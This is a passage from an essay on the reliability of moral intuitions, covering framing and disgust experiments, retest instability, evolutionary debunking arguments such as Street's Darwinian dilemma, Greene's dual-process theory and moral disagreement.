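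Landy and colleagues take this to support the view that people sometimes construct a moral judgment on the spot, to suit the task, rather than consult a settled opinion. But one way of asking may be better than the other. It is hard to know how much weight to give to saving "many" people without seeing a case where fewer are saved, so the side-by-side ratings may be better informed. They could also be worse, if the comparison draws so much attention to the numbers that people forget how the victim dies.

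### Disgust

For some years, psychologists also reported that people judge others more harshly when something unrelated, such as a foul smell, disgusts them. In one experiment, Thalia Wheatley and Jonathan Haidt hypnotised people to feel disgust at a common word like "often". Participants then read about Dan, a student council representative who often picks discussion topics that appeal to both professors and students. Some thought Dan had done something wrong, and one explained that "it just seems like he's up to something".

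If such results were typical, they would cast more doubt on the reliability of moral judgment than framing effects do, because people can see how a question is worded but may not realize that a nearby rubbish bin is affecting their verdict on a stranger.

The evidence that disgust amplifies moral judgment turned out to be weak. In *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?*, Landy and Goodwin (2015) pooled 50 published and unpublished studies in which experimenters induced disgust before or during a moral judgment. The average effect was d = 0.11, and it fell to about zero (−0.01) when they corrected for publication bias. They add that flaws common in these experiments make even the uncorrected figure an upper limit. The effect was strongest for disgusting tastes and smells, so these may still have a small influence.

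These results concern disgust caused by something unrelated to the act being judged. Nobody thinks such disgust is evidence that the act is wrong, and it seems to distort moral judgment only slightly. The results don't settle whether disgust at the act itself is evidence that it is wrong.

The failure of these experiments is part of a wider pattern. In *Priming Effects Are Fake, but Framing Effects Are Real*, Knobe (2025) points out that psychologists once cited framing effects together with *priming* effects as evidence that tiny influences change people's judgments. In a priming effect, something like a hot drink or a dirty desk supposedly changes how someone thinks. Social psychologists have since failed to replicate many priming effects, while the research on framing still appears reliable.

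Knobe suggests that framing effects may reflect stable but conflicting intuitions rather than unstable ones. When he considers the disease problem, he has three intuitions at once: that the certain programme is right under the first description, that the gamble is right under the second, and that the right answer can't differ between them. Each may be stable in the way the Müller-Lyer illusion is.

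Three inconsistent intuitions can't all be true, however long they last, so their stability doesn't change how many are wrong. But it does affect what someone should do about them. If her verdicts on a case merely fluctuated, she could judge it on several days and go with the majority. Repetition won't help if her intuitions are stable but conflict, so she has to decide which one to give up, much as in reflective equilibrium.

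### Demaree-Cotton's defence

Demaree-Cotton accepts that framing effects are real but denies that they make moral intuitions too unreliable to trust. She argues that Sinnott-Armstrong has to show that a given intuition is sufficiently likely to depend on the frame, not just that framing affects people's intuitions. An intuition depends on the frame if the person would have judged differently if the frame alone had changed.

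Demaree-Cotton estimates this likelihood by subtraction. In the experiment about Nick's car, 88% of people gave a certain answer in one order and 66% gave it in the other, so she infers that 22% of answers depended on the order and 78% did not. Across 30 statistically significant framing effects, she finds that an average of 80% of people would have given the same answer under the other frame. Sinnott-Armstrong had said that a belief isn't justified if it has a 45% chance of being false. Demaree-Cotton thinks 80% is good enough for at least some initial justification, though she admits she has no strong intuitions about where to draw the line.

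Her figure is not a truth ratio, though she sometimes treats it as one. If 20% of people would switch, the earlier limits put the truth ratio anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9. A ratio of 0.9 is better for her than the 80% she claims, but 0.1 is far worse. So she may well have shown that framing effects are too weak to discredit moral intuitions, but this doesn't show that the intuitions are reliable.

She also argues that these experiments exaggerate the problem. Researchers have mostly studied strange dilemmas on which people have no firm opinion, and the order of presentation doesn't seem to affect their verdict on Footbridge. Outside ethics, framing affects people less when they hold strong views or have a personal interest. It would be surprising if rewording a question persuaded anyone that torturing a child is permissible. Her argument is plausible, but it is least reassuring about the decisions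 where people most need guidance. Few of us consult our intuitions to find out whether torturing children is wrong, but someone deciding how long to keep a dying relative on a ventilator may be about as unsure as the participants in these studies.

Real situations may also contain several frames at once. If three frames each had an independent 20% chance of determining someone's verdict, the chance that at least one did would be 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. Demaree-Cotton replies that nobody had studied how frames combine. Their effects might well go in opposite directions and partly cancel out.

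McDonald and colleagues object to the subtraction itself. The difference between two groups measures how much the totals changed, not how many individuals would have changed their judgment. Suppose that 60% of one group approve of an act and 40% of the other group do. These totals could arise if 20% of people would switch from approval to disapproval and nobody would switch the other way. They could also arise if 50% would switch from approval to disapproval and 30% would switch the other way, which means 80% would switch in all. The 20% that Demaree-Cotton calculates is therefore the smallest share of people who could be switching, not an estimate of the actual share.

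She does say that she expects nobody to switch in the direction opposite to the frame's usual effect. If she is right, her subtraction is correct. Her guess seems fair for a frame that makes deaths more vivid, but people may respond differently to the same description. To find out, researchers have to give both versions to the same people.

### Asking the same people twice

In *Moral framing effects within subjects*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021) tested four types of framing effect by having the same people answer twice. They argue that experiments with separate groups can't accurately measure how common framing effects are, and conclude that their results strengthen the case against the reliability of some moral judgments. Their effect of d = 0.50 isn't comparable with the average of d = 0.67 that McDonald and colleagues found in earlier experiments with separate groups, because researchers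 calculate *d* differently when the same people answer twice.

People may also change their answers when the frame stays the same. To test this, the same two researchers asked 288 people about six dilemmas in which someone could sacrifice one person to save five, then asked them again six to eight days later. They changed only the characters' names, so that participants would be less likely to remember the cases. People answered on a scale from 1 ("Definitely should do it") to 7 ("Definitely should not do it"), with 4 meaning "Neither".

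The correlation between the first and second ratings was 0.66 on average. It would have been 1 if everyone had kept the same position relative to everyone else, and 0 if the first ratings had been no guide to the second. An earlier study by other researchers had found the same figure. The changes themselves are easier to interpret:

| Type of change | What it means | Average share of ratings |
|---|---|---|
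| Shift | any change of rating, even by one point | 49% |
| Reversal, or revision | a change from one side of the midpoint to the other | 14% |
| Rejection | a change from a verdict to "Neither" | 6% |
| Adoption | a change from "Neither" to a verdict | 5% |

The 49% includes all the other changes, many of which don't change the verdict, since someone who moves from 1 to 2 still thinks that the character should act. Reversals are more serious, and they averaged more than three and a half points on the scale, so these people were not just hesitating around the middle. A reversal rate of 14% means that at least 7% of all the answers are wrong.

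These reversals would not be a concern if people had changed their minds for good reasons. To check this, the researchers asked the same questions a third time a week later, with 241 people in the final sample. People who had reversed a verdict between the first two rounds were more likely than others to change again, whereas a change based on a good reason should usually last. Only 16% said that thinking or talking about the dilemmas had changed their mind about any of them, and these people accounted for about a fifth of the reversals. This evidence isn't conclusive, because people may not know why they changed their minds, but it suggests that most reversals were not made for a reason.

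Some of the changes may be slips by people who misread a case or clicked carelessly, though the researchers excluded anyone who failed an attention check. The available comparisons don't suggest that hard dilemmas produce less stable answers than ordinary moral questions. Rehren's *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time* compared sacrificial dilemmas with the items on two general questionnaires about morality and found that people's answers were about equally stable on three measures.

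The retest results show how Demaree-Cotton's subtraction can miss changes in people's verdicts. If as many people switch from "should" to "should not" as switch the other way, the totals will be the same in both weeks, and the difference between them will be zero. Counting the individuals who change can instead overstate the effect of wording. If 20% of people give different verdicts on two wordings a week apart, some of them would have changed even if the wording had stayed the same. A good experiment on framing therefore needs a second group who read the same wording both times.

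The instability is also widespread. Among the participants, 46% never reversed a verdict, and most of the others reversed only one or two of the six. This counts against the idea that a few careless or confused people cause most of the reversals, which would let everyone else ignore the problem.

### Small shifts in close cases

A defender of moral intuition could accept all these figures and call them tolerable. Most people give the same verdict when a case is reworded, and most give the same verdict a week later.

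Andow, in *Reliable but not home free?*, argues that this overlooks the strength of intuitions. Even if people nearly always give the same verdict, framing can make it seem more or less obvious, and philosophers rely on how obvious a verdict seems when they weigh it against a principle. Suppose a woman gives "Always save the greater number" a credibility of 0.8. She gives the verdict that pushing is wrong 0.82 under one wording and 0.78 under another. She condemns the push both times, so a study that recorded only her verdict would find no framing effect. But if she keeps whichever claim she finds more credible, the first wording leads her to give up the principle and the second to give up the verdict.

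How much the wording matters depends on how she uses the result. Once she sees that the two claims conflict, her confidence that pushing is wrong should be about 48% under the first wording and 41% under the second, by the method from the earlier example about weights. The wording makes little difference if she reports these figures, but a great difference if she has to announce a theory or decide whether to push. Small effects like the corrected 0.22 therefore matter most when the considerations are nearly balanced and someone has to choose.

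McDonald and colleagues add that how much unreliability is tolerable depends on the stakes. A mistake about an imaginary trolley harms no one, but a doctor who describes a treatment by its death rate instead of its survival rate may change a patient's decision to accept it. The patient can partly protect herself by restating the figures in the other form before she answers. If her decision stays the same, she has much less reason to distrust it just because wording sways other people. If it changes, she has learned that the choice was closer than it seemed.

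## Arguments from the causes of a moral belief

A patient who restates survival rates as death rates is checking whether the wording caused her decision. Moral beliefs also have deeper causes, such as upbringing, emotion and natural selection. Some philosophers think that learning about these causes should lead people to give up particular moral beliefs, or even all of them. A *debunking argument* of this kind has two premises:

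1. *The causal premise.* A certain process produced the belief.
2. *The epistemic premise.* The process does not track the truth, so it would have been about as likely to produce the belief if the belief were false.

If both premises are true, the believer should hold the belief less firmly, unless something else supports it.

Courts reason this way about witnesses. In an example from Tersman, a Swedish court found Christer Pettersson guilty of murdering the prime minister, Olof Palme, mainly because Palme's widow had picked him out of a line-up. The Court of Appeal acquitted him after finding that information she received beforehand had pointed her towards him. This finding did not show that he was innocent. Suppose a juror began 30% confident of his guilt, and thought the widow would pick him with probability 0.9 if he was guilty and 0.1 if he was not. The identification would raise the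 juror's confidence to 0.27 / 0.34, or about 79%. If the juror then learned that the widow would have been just as likely to pick him if he was innocent, that confidence should return to 30%, whereas an alibi could lower it well below 30%.

An alibi *rebuts* the belief, because it is evidence that the belief is false. The news about the line-up *undermines* the belief by showing that the support for it is worthless. Debunking arguments in ethics are meant to undermine moral beliefs, so even a successful one leaves open whether the belief is true.

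### Street's dilemma

The most discussed debunking argument starts from evolution. Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, directs it against realism about evaluative truths in general, including truths about what is good and what people have reason to do as well as moral ones. In outline:

1. Natural selection has had an enormous influence on which evaluative judgments people make.
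2. A realist must say either that this influence bears no relation to the evaluative truths or that it bears some relation to them.
3. If it bears no relation, most of our evaluative judgments are probably mistaken.
4. If it bears some relation, this must be because selection favoured ancestors who could grasp the truths, and that is a poor scientific explanation.
5. So realism has no satisfactory account of how evolution and evaluative truth are related.

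To support the first premise, Street lists judgments that people make in nearly every culture, such as that they owe more to their own children than to strangers, that they should repay good treatment, and that someone who does deliberate harm deserves to be shunned or punished. Creatures with the opposite values would have attacked their offspring and rewarded their enemies, and would have left few descendants. Chimpanzees also seem drawn to help those who have groomed them or shared food with them.

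Street thinks selection acted on simple tendencies, like the pull a bird may feel towards feeding its chicks, and that these tendencies shaped what people came to judge on reflection. She doesn't claim that anyone inherits a belief such as "One ought to help those who help you". If we had evolved more like lions, men might feel called upon to kill other men's children, and the mothers might not hold it against them. She admits that the evolutionary details are speculative and makes her argument conditional on their being roughly true.

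To illustrate the third premise, she says that a realist who denies any relation is like someone who sets out for Bermuda and lets the wind and tides carry the boat. The boat might arrive, but only by luck. Suppose there are six basic questions about value, each with three possible answers, and every combination of answers is equally likely to be correct. Selection would then have had a 1 in 729 chance of leading us to the right answer to all six, and we should expect to be wrong about four of them.

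A realist can object that people have also shaped their values by reflecting on them and rejecting some. Street replies that reflection only tests some evaluative judgments against others, so if selection has contaminated them all, the judgments we rely on to test the rest are contaminated too. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks reflection gives independent access to the truth. But contamination alone doesn't show that most of our judgments are *mistaken*. That claim also needs something like the assumption that all possible combinations of evaluative judgments are equally likely to be true, and a realist can deny that "Agony is a reason to seek more of it" was ever as likely to be true as its opposite. Without that assumption, the argument only removes whatever support our evolved reactions gave our judgments.

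The fourth premise compares two explanations of why people value, say, their children's survival. On the *tracking account*, ancestors did better because they perceived a truth about what was valuable. On the *adaptive link account*, they did better because valuing their children led them to care for them, whether or not it was true that they should. Street thinks the adaptive link account is much better, for three reasons. It doesn't assume any evaluative truths. It is clearer, since failing to notice a predator gets an animal eaten, but failing to notice a non-natural truth has no similar effect. And it explains more, including the widespread tendency to treat members of other groups worse. The tracking account would have to explain this tendency by supposing that outsiders really do matter less, which is implausible.

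Derek Parfit suggested that we were selected for our ability to respond to reasons, as cheetahs were for speed. This version of the tracking account is harder to dismiss, since a general ability to reason presumably helped our ancestors. But it helped them by letting them reason well about food and predators, and we would need a further argument to show that the same ability lets us find moral truths.

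Naturalists answer more directly that if moral facts are natural facts, for example about what makes people flourish, our ancestors may well have benefited from noticing them. Street thinks this only postpones the problem, because we still have to judge which natural facts are moral, and natural selection has influenced that judgment too. If our attitudes determine which natural facts are moral, the view escapes her argument, but she no longer counts it as realism.

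Her own solution is to give up realism. If what is valuable depends on what we would value after reflection, it is no surprise that values shaped by evolution lead us towards it. But this implies that if we had evolved like lions, and still approved of killing other men's children after full reflection, killing them would have been right. Many realists will find that harder to believe than any coincidence. Scarfone (2018), in *The Trouble About Moral Facts*, therefore classes the evolutionary argument as debunking a theory about morality, not the justification of people's moral beliefs.

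### Enoch and the value of survival

Realists can try to explain the match between evolved beliefs and moral truths without supposing that either causes the other. Enoch (2010), in *The epistemological challenge to metanormative realism*, agrees that realists need to explain how people have access to normative truths, and tries to do so. His explanation assumes that survival, or whatever else evolution "aims" at, is at least somewhat good. Selection led us to value things that promote survival. Since survival is good, those things tend to be good too, so the beliefs that selection favoured tend to be true.

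Philosophers call this a *third-factor* explanation because a third factor, the value of survival, links the beliefs to the truths. In *Against Minimalist Responses to Moral Debunking Arguments*, Korman and Locke (2020) count seventeen philosophers who have advanced or defended replies of this general kind, including Parfit and Huemer.

This explanation assumes that survival is good, which is one of the beliefs under suspicion. Vavova, in *Debunking Evolutionary Debunking*, reports that Street calls such assumptions "trivially question-begging", and agrees that there is something fishy about granting that evolution was a bad influence and then concluding that we were lucky enough to end up with true beliefs. A creature that had evolved like a lion could argue in the same way that killing a rival's cubs is good, that selection led it to think so, and that selection therefore led it to the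 truth.

Enoch can reply that his aim is to show how our beliefs could be reliable if realism is true, not to convince someone who has given up all of them. This seems to me to answer the charge that realism makes reliability inexplicable. But it doesn't help someone who already doubts whether her values are better than the lion's. It also doesn't explain which evolved beliefs are true, since favouring one's own group presumably promoted survival too.

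### Does the argument prove too much?

Vavova mainly objects to the step from the claim that evolution influenced our evaluative beliefs to the conclusion that we cannot rationally maintain them. On one reading, Street supports this step with the principle that you can't rationally keep a belief unless you have good reason to think it true. She compares evolution to a careless hypnotist. You have reason to think your belief about where Rutherford Hayes came in the order of US presidents is true if you learned it from a competent teacher, but not if a hypnotist implanted it.

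The debunker can keep Enoch from citing the value of survival only by requiring a "good" reason to be independent of all the beliefs in question. Vavova points out that perception also fails this requirement. We can check our eyes against our ears, but if we set aside everything we have learned through the senses, we have nothing left to check them against. We also lose the theory of evolution, so the argument undermines its own first premise. The result is a general sceptical argument that can be made without appealing to evolution.

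This is a serious problem for the principle, but a debunker could choose a weaker one. If we can rely on perception, science explains why our eyes are mostly accurate, and the explanation involves the things we see. Even if we can also rely on our moral beliefs, the scientific explanation of why we have them involves no moral truths. A principle that requires us to give up beliefs only in the second kind of case would let us keep the beliefs we form through perception.

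On the other reading, the debunker claims to have positive evidence that our moral beliefs are mistaken. Vavova replies that nobody can show this without assuming something about what morality is like. To know that adaptive beliefs differ from true ones, we need some idea of which moral beliefs are true. If the debunker asks us to set aside all our moral beliefs, we cannot tell whether evolution misled us, but if she lets us keep some, we may be able to use them to correct the others. In a later paper, *The Limits of Rational Belief Revision*, Vavova develops this into a dilemma for the debunker.

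Vavova seems right about evidence of error, but a process can fail to support a belief even if we don't know that it leads to error. Suppose you learn that you believe the number of stars is even only because you took a pill that causes this belief. You can see that the pill is no evidence without having any view about the number of stars. You do need to assume that the pill has no connection with the stars, and the debunker similarly needs to assume that natural selection had no connection with moral truth. But the debunker's assumption is about what kind of facts moral facts are, and it doesn't require a view about which acts are right. So Vavova's objection works well against the conclusion that most of our moral beliefs are false, but less well against the conclusion that evolution gives them no support.

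### Could we easily have been wrong?

Justin Clarke-Doane asks what a debunker could show that would undermine a belief. In *Modal Security* (2019), Clarke-Doane and Baras examine the principle that evidence undermines a belief only if it gives us reason to doubt that the belief is sensitive or safe. A belief is *sensitive* if we would not have held it had it been false, and *safe*, roughly, if we could not easily have been wrong.

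The principle appears to block Street's argument. If a basic moral truth, such as that agony is bad, could not have been false, then belief in it is automatically sensitive on the standard view of such conditionals. The belief is also safe if neither the truth nor our believing it could easily have been different. The evolutionary story helps the realist on this second point, because the stronger the pressure on our ancestors to dislike agony, the less easily we could have ended up liking it. This reassurance doesn't extend to every moral belief, since people could easily have gone on believing that slavery was permissible.

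We can test the principle with another pill. Suppose the pill makes people believe that the ten-billionth digit of pi is 7. The digit happens to be 7, and the pill's recipe could not easily have been different. Someone who took it could not easily have been wrong about the digit, but she should surely stop relying on her belief once she learns where it came from. Clarke-Doane and Baras hold that alleged counterexamples are either incoherent or involve a failure of safety or sensitivity. Here, they could say that learning about the pill gives her reason to doubt that the digit is 7, and therefore to doubt that her belief is safe.

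That is a fair answer, but Street can say the same about ethics. We may conclude that our belief about agony is safe only if we may assume that agony is bad. If the pill-taker may not assume that the digit is 7, we need a reason why we may assume that agony is bad. This is the same disagreement as the one about Enoch's reply. *Debunking Epistemic Achievement and Undermining Defeat* (2022) rejects the principle for a different reason, arguing that it is false if knowledge is an achievement arising from the knower's intellectual virtue.

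Clarke-Doane has a stronger argument from mathematics. *Debunking Arguments* contends that debunking arguments undermine mathematics if they undermine morality, and that the two seem to differ partly because people confuse arithmetic with logic. An ancestor who saw two lions enter a cave and one leave did well to infer that one was still inside, but the inference helped him survive because of a fact about lions, which we can state in pure logic without mentioning numbers. The example therefore doesn't show that evolution vindicates arithmetic. A debunker who wants to keep mathematics could adopt Harman's view that science supports it indirectly, but would then have to accept the drawbacks of that view.

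### Singer and Greene's selective version

Peter Singer and the psychologist and philosopher Joshua Greene want to debunk only some moral beliefs. Their main target is the kind of verdict that consequentialists reject, such as the one on Footbridge:

1. People condemn pushing the man, but not turning the trolley, because pushing triggers an automatic emotional reaction to close-up violence.
2. Whether violence is close-up makes no moral difference.
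3. So the difference between the two verdicts is no evidence of a moral difference between the acts.
4. The judgment that five deaths are worse than one comes from reasoning and does not have this defect.
5. So we should give more weight to saving the greater number.

The first premise rests partly on a brain-imaging study that Greene and colleagues published in 2001. When participants considered Footbridge, brain areas associated with emotion became more active, whereas the original trolley case engaged areas associated with reasoning. Singer's evolutionary explanation is that for most of human history, people could kill each other only at close range, with their hands or with sticks and stones, so there was no evolutionary pressure to develop an emotional response to killing by lever or switch.

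Singer then says that the fact that a way of killing was already possible a million years ago has no moral importance. Tersman points out that Singer has explained only why people came to condemn the push, and that the push may still be wrong for a different reason, such as the rights that Thomson mentions. Tersman thinks Singer does better to argue that if we can explain the reaction without assuming a moral difference, the reaction gives us no reason to believe in one.

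That improved argument is essentially Harman's, and it is hard to limit to only some moral beliefs. Natural selection can presumably also explain why people think death and pain are bad. Kahane accordingly argues in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* that using such arguments in normative ethics is incompatible with the sweeping version that Street and Richard Joyce defend. Singer and Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek have replied that evolution would not favour impartial concern for strangers, so reason must be responsible for it. But someone may reach impartiality by generalising from the evolved belief that her own family's suffering is bad, and generalising that belief gives it no support if it had none before.

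### Does thinking harder favour the greater number?

The fourth premise rests on Greene's *dual-process theory*, which says that fast, effortless and unconscious processes typically produce judgments that fit best with rights and duties, while slow, effortful and conscious ones typically produce judgments that fit best with weighing costs and benefits. Footbridge triggers a strong fast reaction that slow thinking rarely overrides, while Switch triggers little or none. If this is right, people should be less willing to push when they are prevented from thinking and more willing when they are encouraged to think.

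*Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, a 2025 critique of the theory, describes how Greene and colleagues tested this in 2008. Participants read dilemmas that appeared on a screen one character at a time while digits scrolled past underneath. In the harder condition, they also had to press a key whenever they saw a 5. As predicted, the extra task slowed judgments in favour of sacrificing one person, but this doesn't show that it changed what people decided. *A Dual Process Theory of Ethical Judgement*, a set of lecture notes, describes a later experiment in which time pressure made people less willing to accept a sacrifice when it would save relatively few people, but not when it would save the most.

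Larger experiments have been less favourable to the theory. *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making* compared 543 people who had to answer quickly with 559 who had to wait. Those who answered quickly favoured the sacrifice in 48.6% of dilemmas, and those who waited did so in 45.3%. This difference is in the opposite direction from what the theory predicts, and it is small enough to be due to chance.

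*The effect of cognitive load, ego depletion, induction and time restriction* (Rehren, 2024) pooled 68 published studies with 14,003 participants. The experimenters gave people a distracting task (cognitive load), tired or stressed them beforehand (ego depletion), prompted them to think carefully or follow their gut (induction), or controlled how long they took (time restriction). The statistic *g* is a version of *d* corrected for small samples, and a positive value means more thinking went with more willingness to sacrifice one person.

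| Results included | Estimate (*g*) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All studies | 0.06 | 0.00 to 0.12 |
| Only "personal" dilemmas, such as Footbridge | 0.03 | −0.06 to 0.13 |
| Only personal dilemmas that divide opinion | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
| Several manipulations used together | −0.09 | −0.18 to 0.00 |
| Studies that confirmed their manipulation had worked | 0.11 | 0.01 to 0.21 |
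| All studies, after adding 17 hypothetical missing results | −0.02 | −0.09 to 0.05 |

The overall estimate just misses statistical significance (*p* = 0.057), and the effect would be tiny even if it were real. If opinion is evenly divided, a *g* of 0.06 means that about 51% of people would accept the sacrifice after more thought and 49% after less. At the top of the confidence interval, the figures are still only 52% and 48%. A second method of correcting for publication bias gave −0.11, a significant effect in the opposite direction, but this method tends to overcorrect.

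Some psychologists object to ordinary dilemmas because refusing to push might show either respect for a rule or indifference to the five. Researchers can separate these explanations by adding cases in which the harmful act would do more harm than good, so that even a consequentialist should refuse. Comparing answers to the two kinds of case gives a separate measure of concern for consequences. In the 12 studies that allowed this comparison, thinking increased the measure by 0.11, but the interval again included zero (−0.01 to 0.23).

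The best evidence left for Greene is the estimate of 0.11 from studies with a successful manipulation check. But Rehren found no significant difference between these studies and the rest, and the estimate isn't corrected for publication bias. Greene could say the manipulations were mostly too weak to change how people think, but then the studies wouldn't support his theory either. He could also say sacrificial dilemmas are a poor measure of consequentialist thinking. Rehren finds this plausible but points out that most of the evidence for the theory comes from such dilemmas. The results varied widely, so thinking may have a larger effect in some conditions.

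These findings weaken the fourth premise of the selective argument. If people who think longer are no more likely to favour saving the five, we can't claim on this evidence that reason especially supports consequentialist verdicts. The evidence doesn't affect the first premise, since pushing may well cause an emotional reaction even if thinking harder doesn't overcome it.

### Berker's objection

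Even if the psychology were beyond doubt, the selective argument might not need it. In 2009, the philosopher Selim Berker argued that the argument's conclusion depends on its second premise, that close-up violence makes no moral difference. This is a moral judgment, which a brain scan cannot establish. If we accept it, comparing Footbridge with Switch is enough to show that our verdicts respond to something irrelevant, whichever part of the brain is involved. If we think instead that shoving someone to his death does matter morally, learning that emotion alerts us to it gives us no reason to ignore the emotion.

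In a 2014 reply, Greene accepts that science needs a moral premise to reach a moral conclusion, but says that it can reveal what our judgments are responding to, which we may not know. People are much more willing to drop the man through a trapdoor by throwing a switch than to push him, although both acts use his body to stop the trolley. Few would have guessed that their verdict depended so much on bodily contact, or would defend it on that basis.

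I think Berker is right about neuroscience and Greene is right about psychology. The trapdoor comparison is informative, but it relies on asking people questions and would be just as informative without any brain scans. A defender of the Footbridge verdict could still say that both acts are wrong and that bodily contact merely makes the wrong easier to see.

Greene also argues that we should trust our automatic reactions less when a problem is new to us, because they work well when genes, culture or personal experience have had a chance to shape them by trial and error. This argument does not depend on calling any particular feature irrelevant. Tersman compares these reactions to the hunches of a mountain guide, which are worth following on the mountain but not in the Australian bush. But we can check a guide's hunches by seeing whether we get lost, and we have no such check on moral reactions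 to familiar problems. It is also not obvious that Footbridge is unfamiliar, since people have long pushed each other off high places, even if runaway trolleys are rare.

### Rini's regress

Regina Rini turns Berker's point into a challenge for selective debunking in general. To debunk the verdict on Footbridge, Greene must judge that bodily force is irrelevant. A psychological process also produced that judgment, so we can ask whether that process responds only to relevant features. Patients with damage to part of the prefrontal cortex, for example, are more willing to approve of sacrifices like the push. A critic might take this to show that people who see nothing special in bodily force are missing something. To answer, Greene would need a further judgment about which psychological influences are good ones, and that judgment has causes too. He must either keep defending one judgment with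 another forever, stop at a judgment he has not defended against debunking, or accept doubt about every moral judgment, including his own.

The regress is a problem for anyone who says that we must vindicate the causes of a moral judgment before we may use it. It is less of a problem for someone who accepts Huemer's principle, because she may rely on a judgment until she has grounds for doubting it. She can end the regress at "Bodily force is irrelevant" if that seems true to her and she has no reason to doubt it. But the same principle initially lets her rely on the verdict that pushing is wrong, so she has to decide which of the two is more credible, and the debunking argument becomes one more consideration in a search for reflective equilibrium.

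Rini's challenge also has less force against critics who rely only on factors that both sides consider irrelevant, such as wording. Sinhababu's proposal to measure a process by its non-moral results also avoids the regress, if accuracy outside ethics carries over to moral judgment.

### May's dilemma

The philosopher Joshua May doubts that critics can debunk a large class of moral beliefs by pointing to their causes. They would have to identify an influence that is both *substantial*, meaning that the beliefs would lose their main basis without it, and *irrelevant* to whether the beliefs are true. He argues that the influences psychologists report are rarely both. The wording of a scenario and stray smells are clearly irrelevant, but their effects are modest or close to zero. Whether someone caused harm intentionally has a large effect on how people judge him, but most of us think intent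 is relevant.

A famous study of parole boards illustrates how hard it is to find an irrelevant influence on a decision that matters. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Cognitive Science* cites it as showing that Israeli boards were more lenient after meals than when hungry. Hunger would be such an influence. But critics pointed out that prisoners without lawyers tended to have their hearings just before the meal breaks, which might explain much of the difference. That influence would not be irrelevant, since having a lawyer affects how well the board understands a prisoner's case.

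May's dilemma is persuasive against sweeping conclusions drawn from laboratory experiments, but these experiments mostly test influences that last a few minutes. A slaveholder's upbringing and financial interests affected his beliefs about slavery for his whole life, and these influences were both substantial and irrelevant to whether slavery was wrong. May can accept this, since he allows that debunking may succeed against particular beliefs, but some of the worst moral mistakes in history seem to have had causes of this kind.

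Bodily force in Footbridge is a harder case for him. The trapdoor comparison shows that it substantially influences people's verdicts, so the remaining question is whether it is morally relevant. Singer and Greene think it obviously isn't, while Thomson's appeal to rights implies that it is. More experiments could measure how much the force affects people's verdicts, but they won't settle this disagreement.

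## What agreement and disagreement show

Singer and Thomson know the same facts about Footbridge and still disagree about whether bodily force matters. Many other moral disputes would end if both sides agreed on the facts, so we learn little from how often people disagree until we know what they disagree about.

### Disagreements that facts would settle

Suppose two people disagree about capital punishment only because one of them thinks it prevents murders. Whether the death penalty significantly deterred crime in Texas in the 1980s is a factual question, which Elga (2006) uses as an example in *Reflection and Disagreement*. If crime statistics led the two people to the same answer, they would no longer disagree about capital punishment, so their dispute is no evidence that they hold different moral principles.

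In 1954, Richard Brandt described a harder case, in which Hopi children tortured their pet birds and neither the children nor their elders seemed to think this wrong. Brandt could not find a factual belief that explained why they disagreed with him, since the Hopi seemed fully aware that the birds felt pain. Killoren takes this to be a *fundamental* disagreement, one that would survive agreement on the facts. That is hard to prove, because an observer can always have missed a relevant belief, such as a belief that the birds would be compensated in another life.

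### How much people disagree

The philosophers' verdicts on Switch and Footbridge come from the 2020 PhilPapers Survey, which also asked about moral theories and practical questions.

| Question | Most popular answer | Other answers |
|---|---|---|
| Switch | turn the trolley, 63% | don't turn it, 13% |
| Footbridge | don't push, 56% | push, 22% |
| Moral theory | virtue ethics, 37% | deontology, 32%; consequentialism, 31% |
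| First-trimester abortion | permissible, 82% | impermissible, 13% |
| Capital punishment | impermissible, 75% | permissible, 18% |

Virtue ethics starts from good character, and deontology starts from duties that can forbid an act even when it would have the best outcome. Respondents could accept more than one theory. If exactly one of the three is correct, at least 63% of these philosophers don't accept it. They agree much more about abortion and capital punishment than about the theories meant to explain such judgments.

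Derek Parfit argued that the disagreement among moral theories is shallower than it looks, because the best versions of Kantianism, consequentialism and contractualism agree about which acts are wrong. But if philosophers have revised each theory to fit the same intuitions, this agreement adds little support beyond the intuitions themselves.

People in different countries rank the trolley cases in the same order but disagree about how acceptable each sacrifice is. In all 42 countries that Awad and colleagues studied, support for the sacrifice in Loop averaged 72% and fell between support in Switch and support in Footbridge. The gap between Loop and Footbridge varied considerably between countries, even those with large samples, which suggests that culture strongly affects how people judge the push in Footbridge.

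Some of this variation may have little to do with evidence about right and wrong. Awad and colleagues found that people were less willing to endorse a sacrifice in countries with low *relational mobility*, where it is hard to replace one's friends and partners. The correlation was 0.67 for Switch and 0.64 for Footbridge. Earlier research had found that people distrust those who endorse such sacrifices, so endorsing one may be riskier where a lost friend is hard to replace. The explanation is tentative, because researchers had shown the distrust only in Western societies.

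Slavery is the most troubling example from history. Most people today condemn it, but many societies practised it for centuries, which suggests that most people who have ever lived found it permissible. Killoren points out that nobody has verified this. People may have kept slaves for profit while feeling that it was wrong, or while avoiding the question. He adds that the population has grown so much since 1800 that opponents of slavery might be the majority overall, even if everyone before then accepted it. That suggestion is doubtful, because the usual demographic estimates put most births before 1800.

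### The equally careful opponent

Suppose you think that pushing the man is wrong, and a friend who is as well informed and careful as you are thinks it is right. The argument that you should become less confident goes as follows:

1. Before either of you considered the case, you thought that if you disagreed about it, your friend would be as likely to be right as you. She is then your *epistemic peer* on the question.
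2. You now learn that she disagrees, and you learn nothing else that favours either of you.
3. If someone you count as a peer disagrees with you, you should think her as likely to be right as you are. This is the *equal weight view*.
4. So you should be no more confident in your verdict than in hers.

Elga defends the third premise with the example of a horse race. You think Horse A won, and a friend whose eyesight you trust as much as your own thinks Horse B did. Suppose you could reasonably be 70% confident of being right whenever the two of you disagreed. After 100 such disagreements, without learning any of the results, you would expect to have been right about 70 times and conclude that you are the better judge. But you have learned only that the two of you often disagree, which can't show that your friend made most of the mistakes.

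Thomas Kelly holds instead that the person who assessed the evidence correctly may remain confident. Elga replies that even someone who judged the races better than her friend would get no evidence of this by comparing their answers. That seems right, though it leaves a gap between what the evidence supports and what a person can tell it supports.

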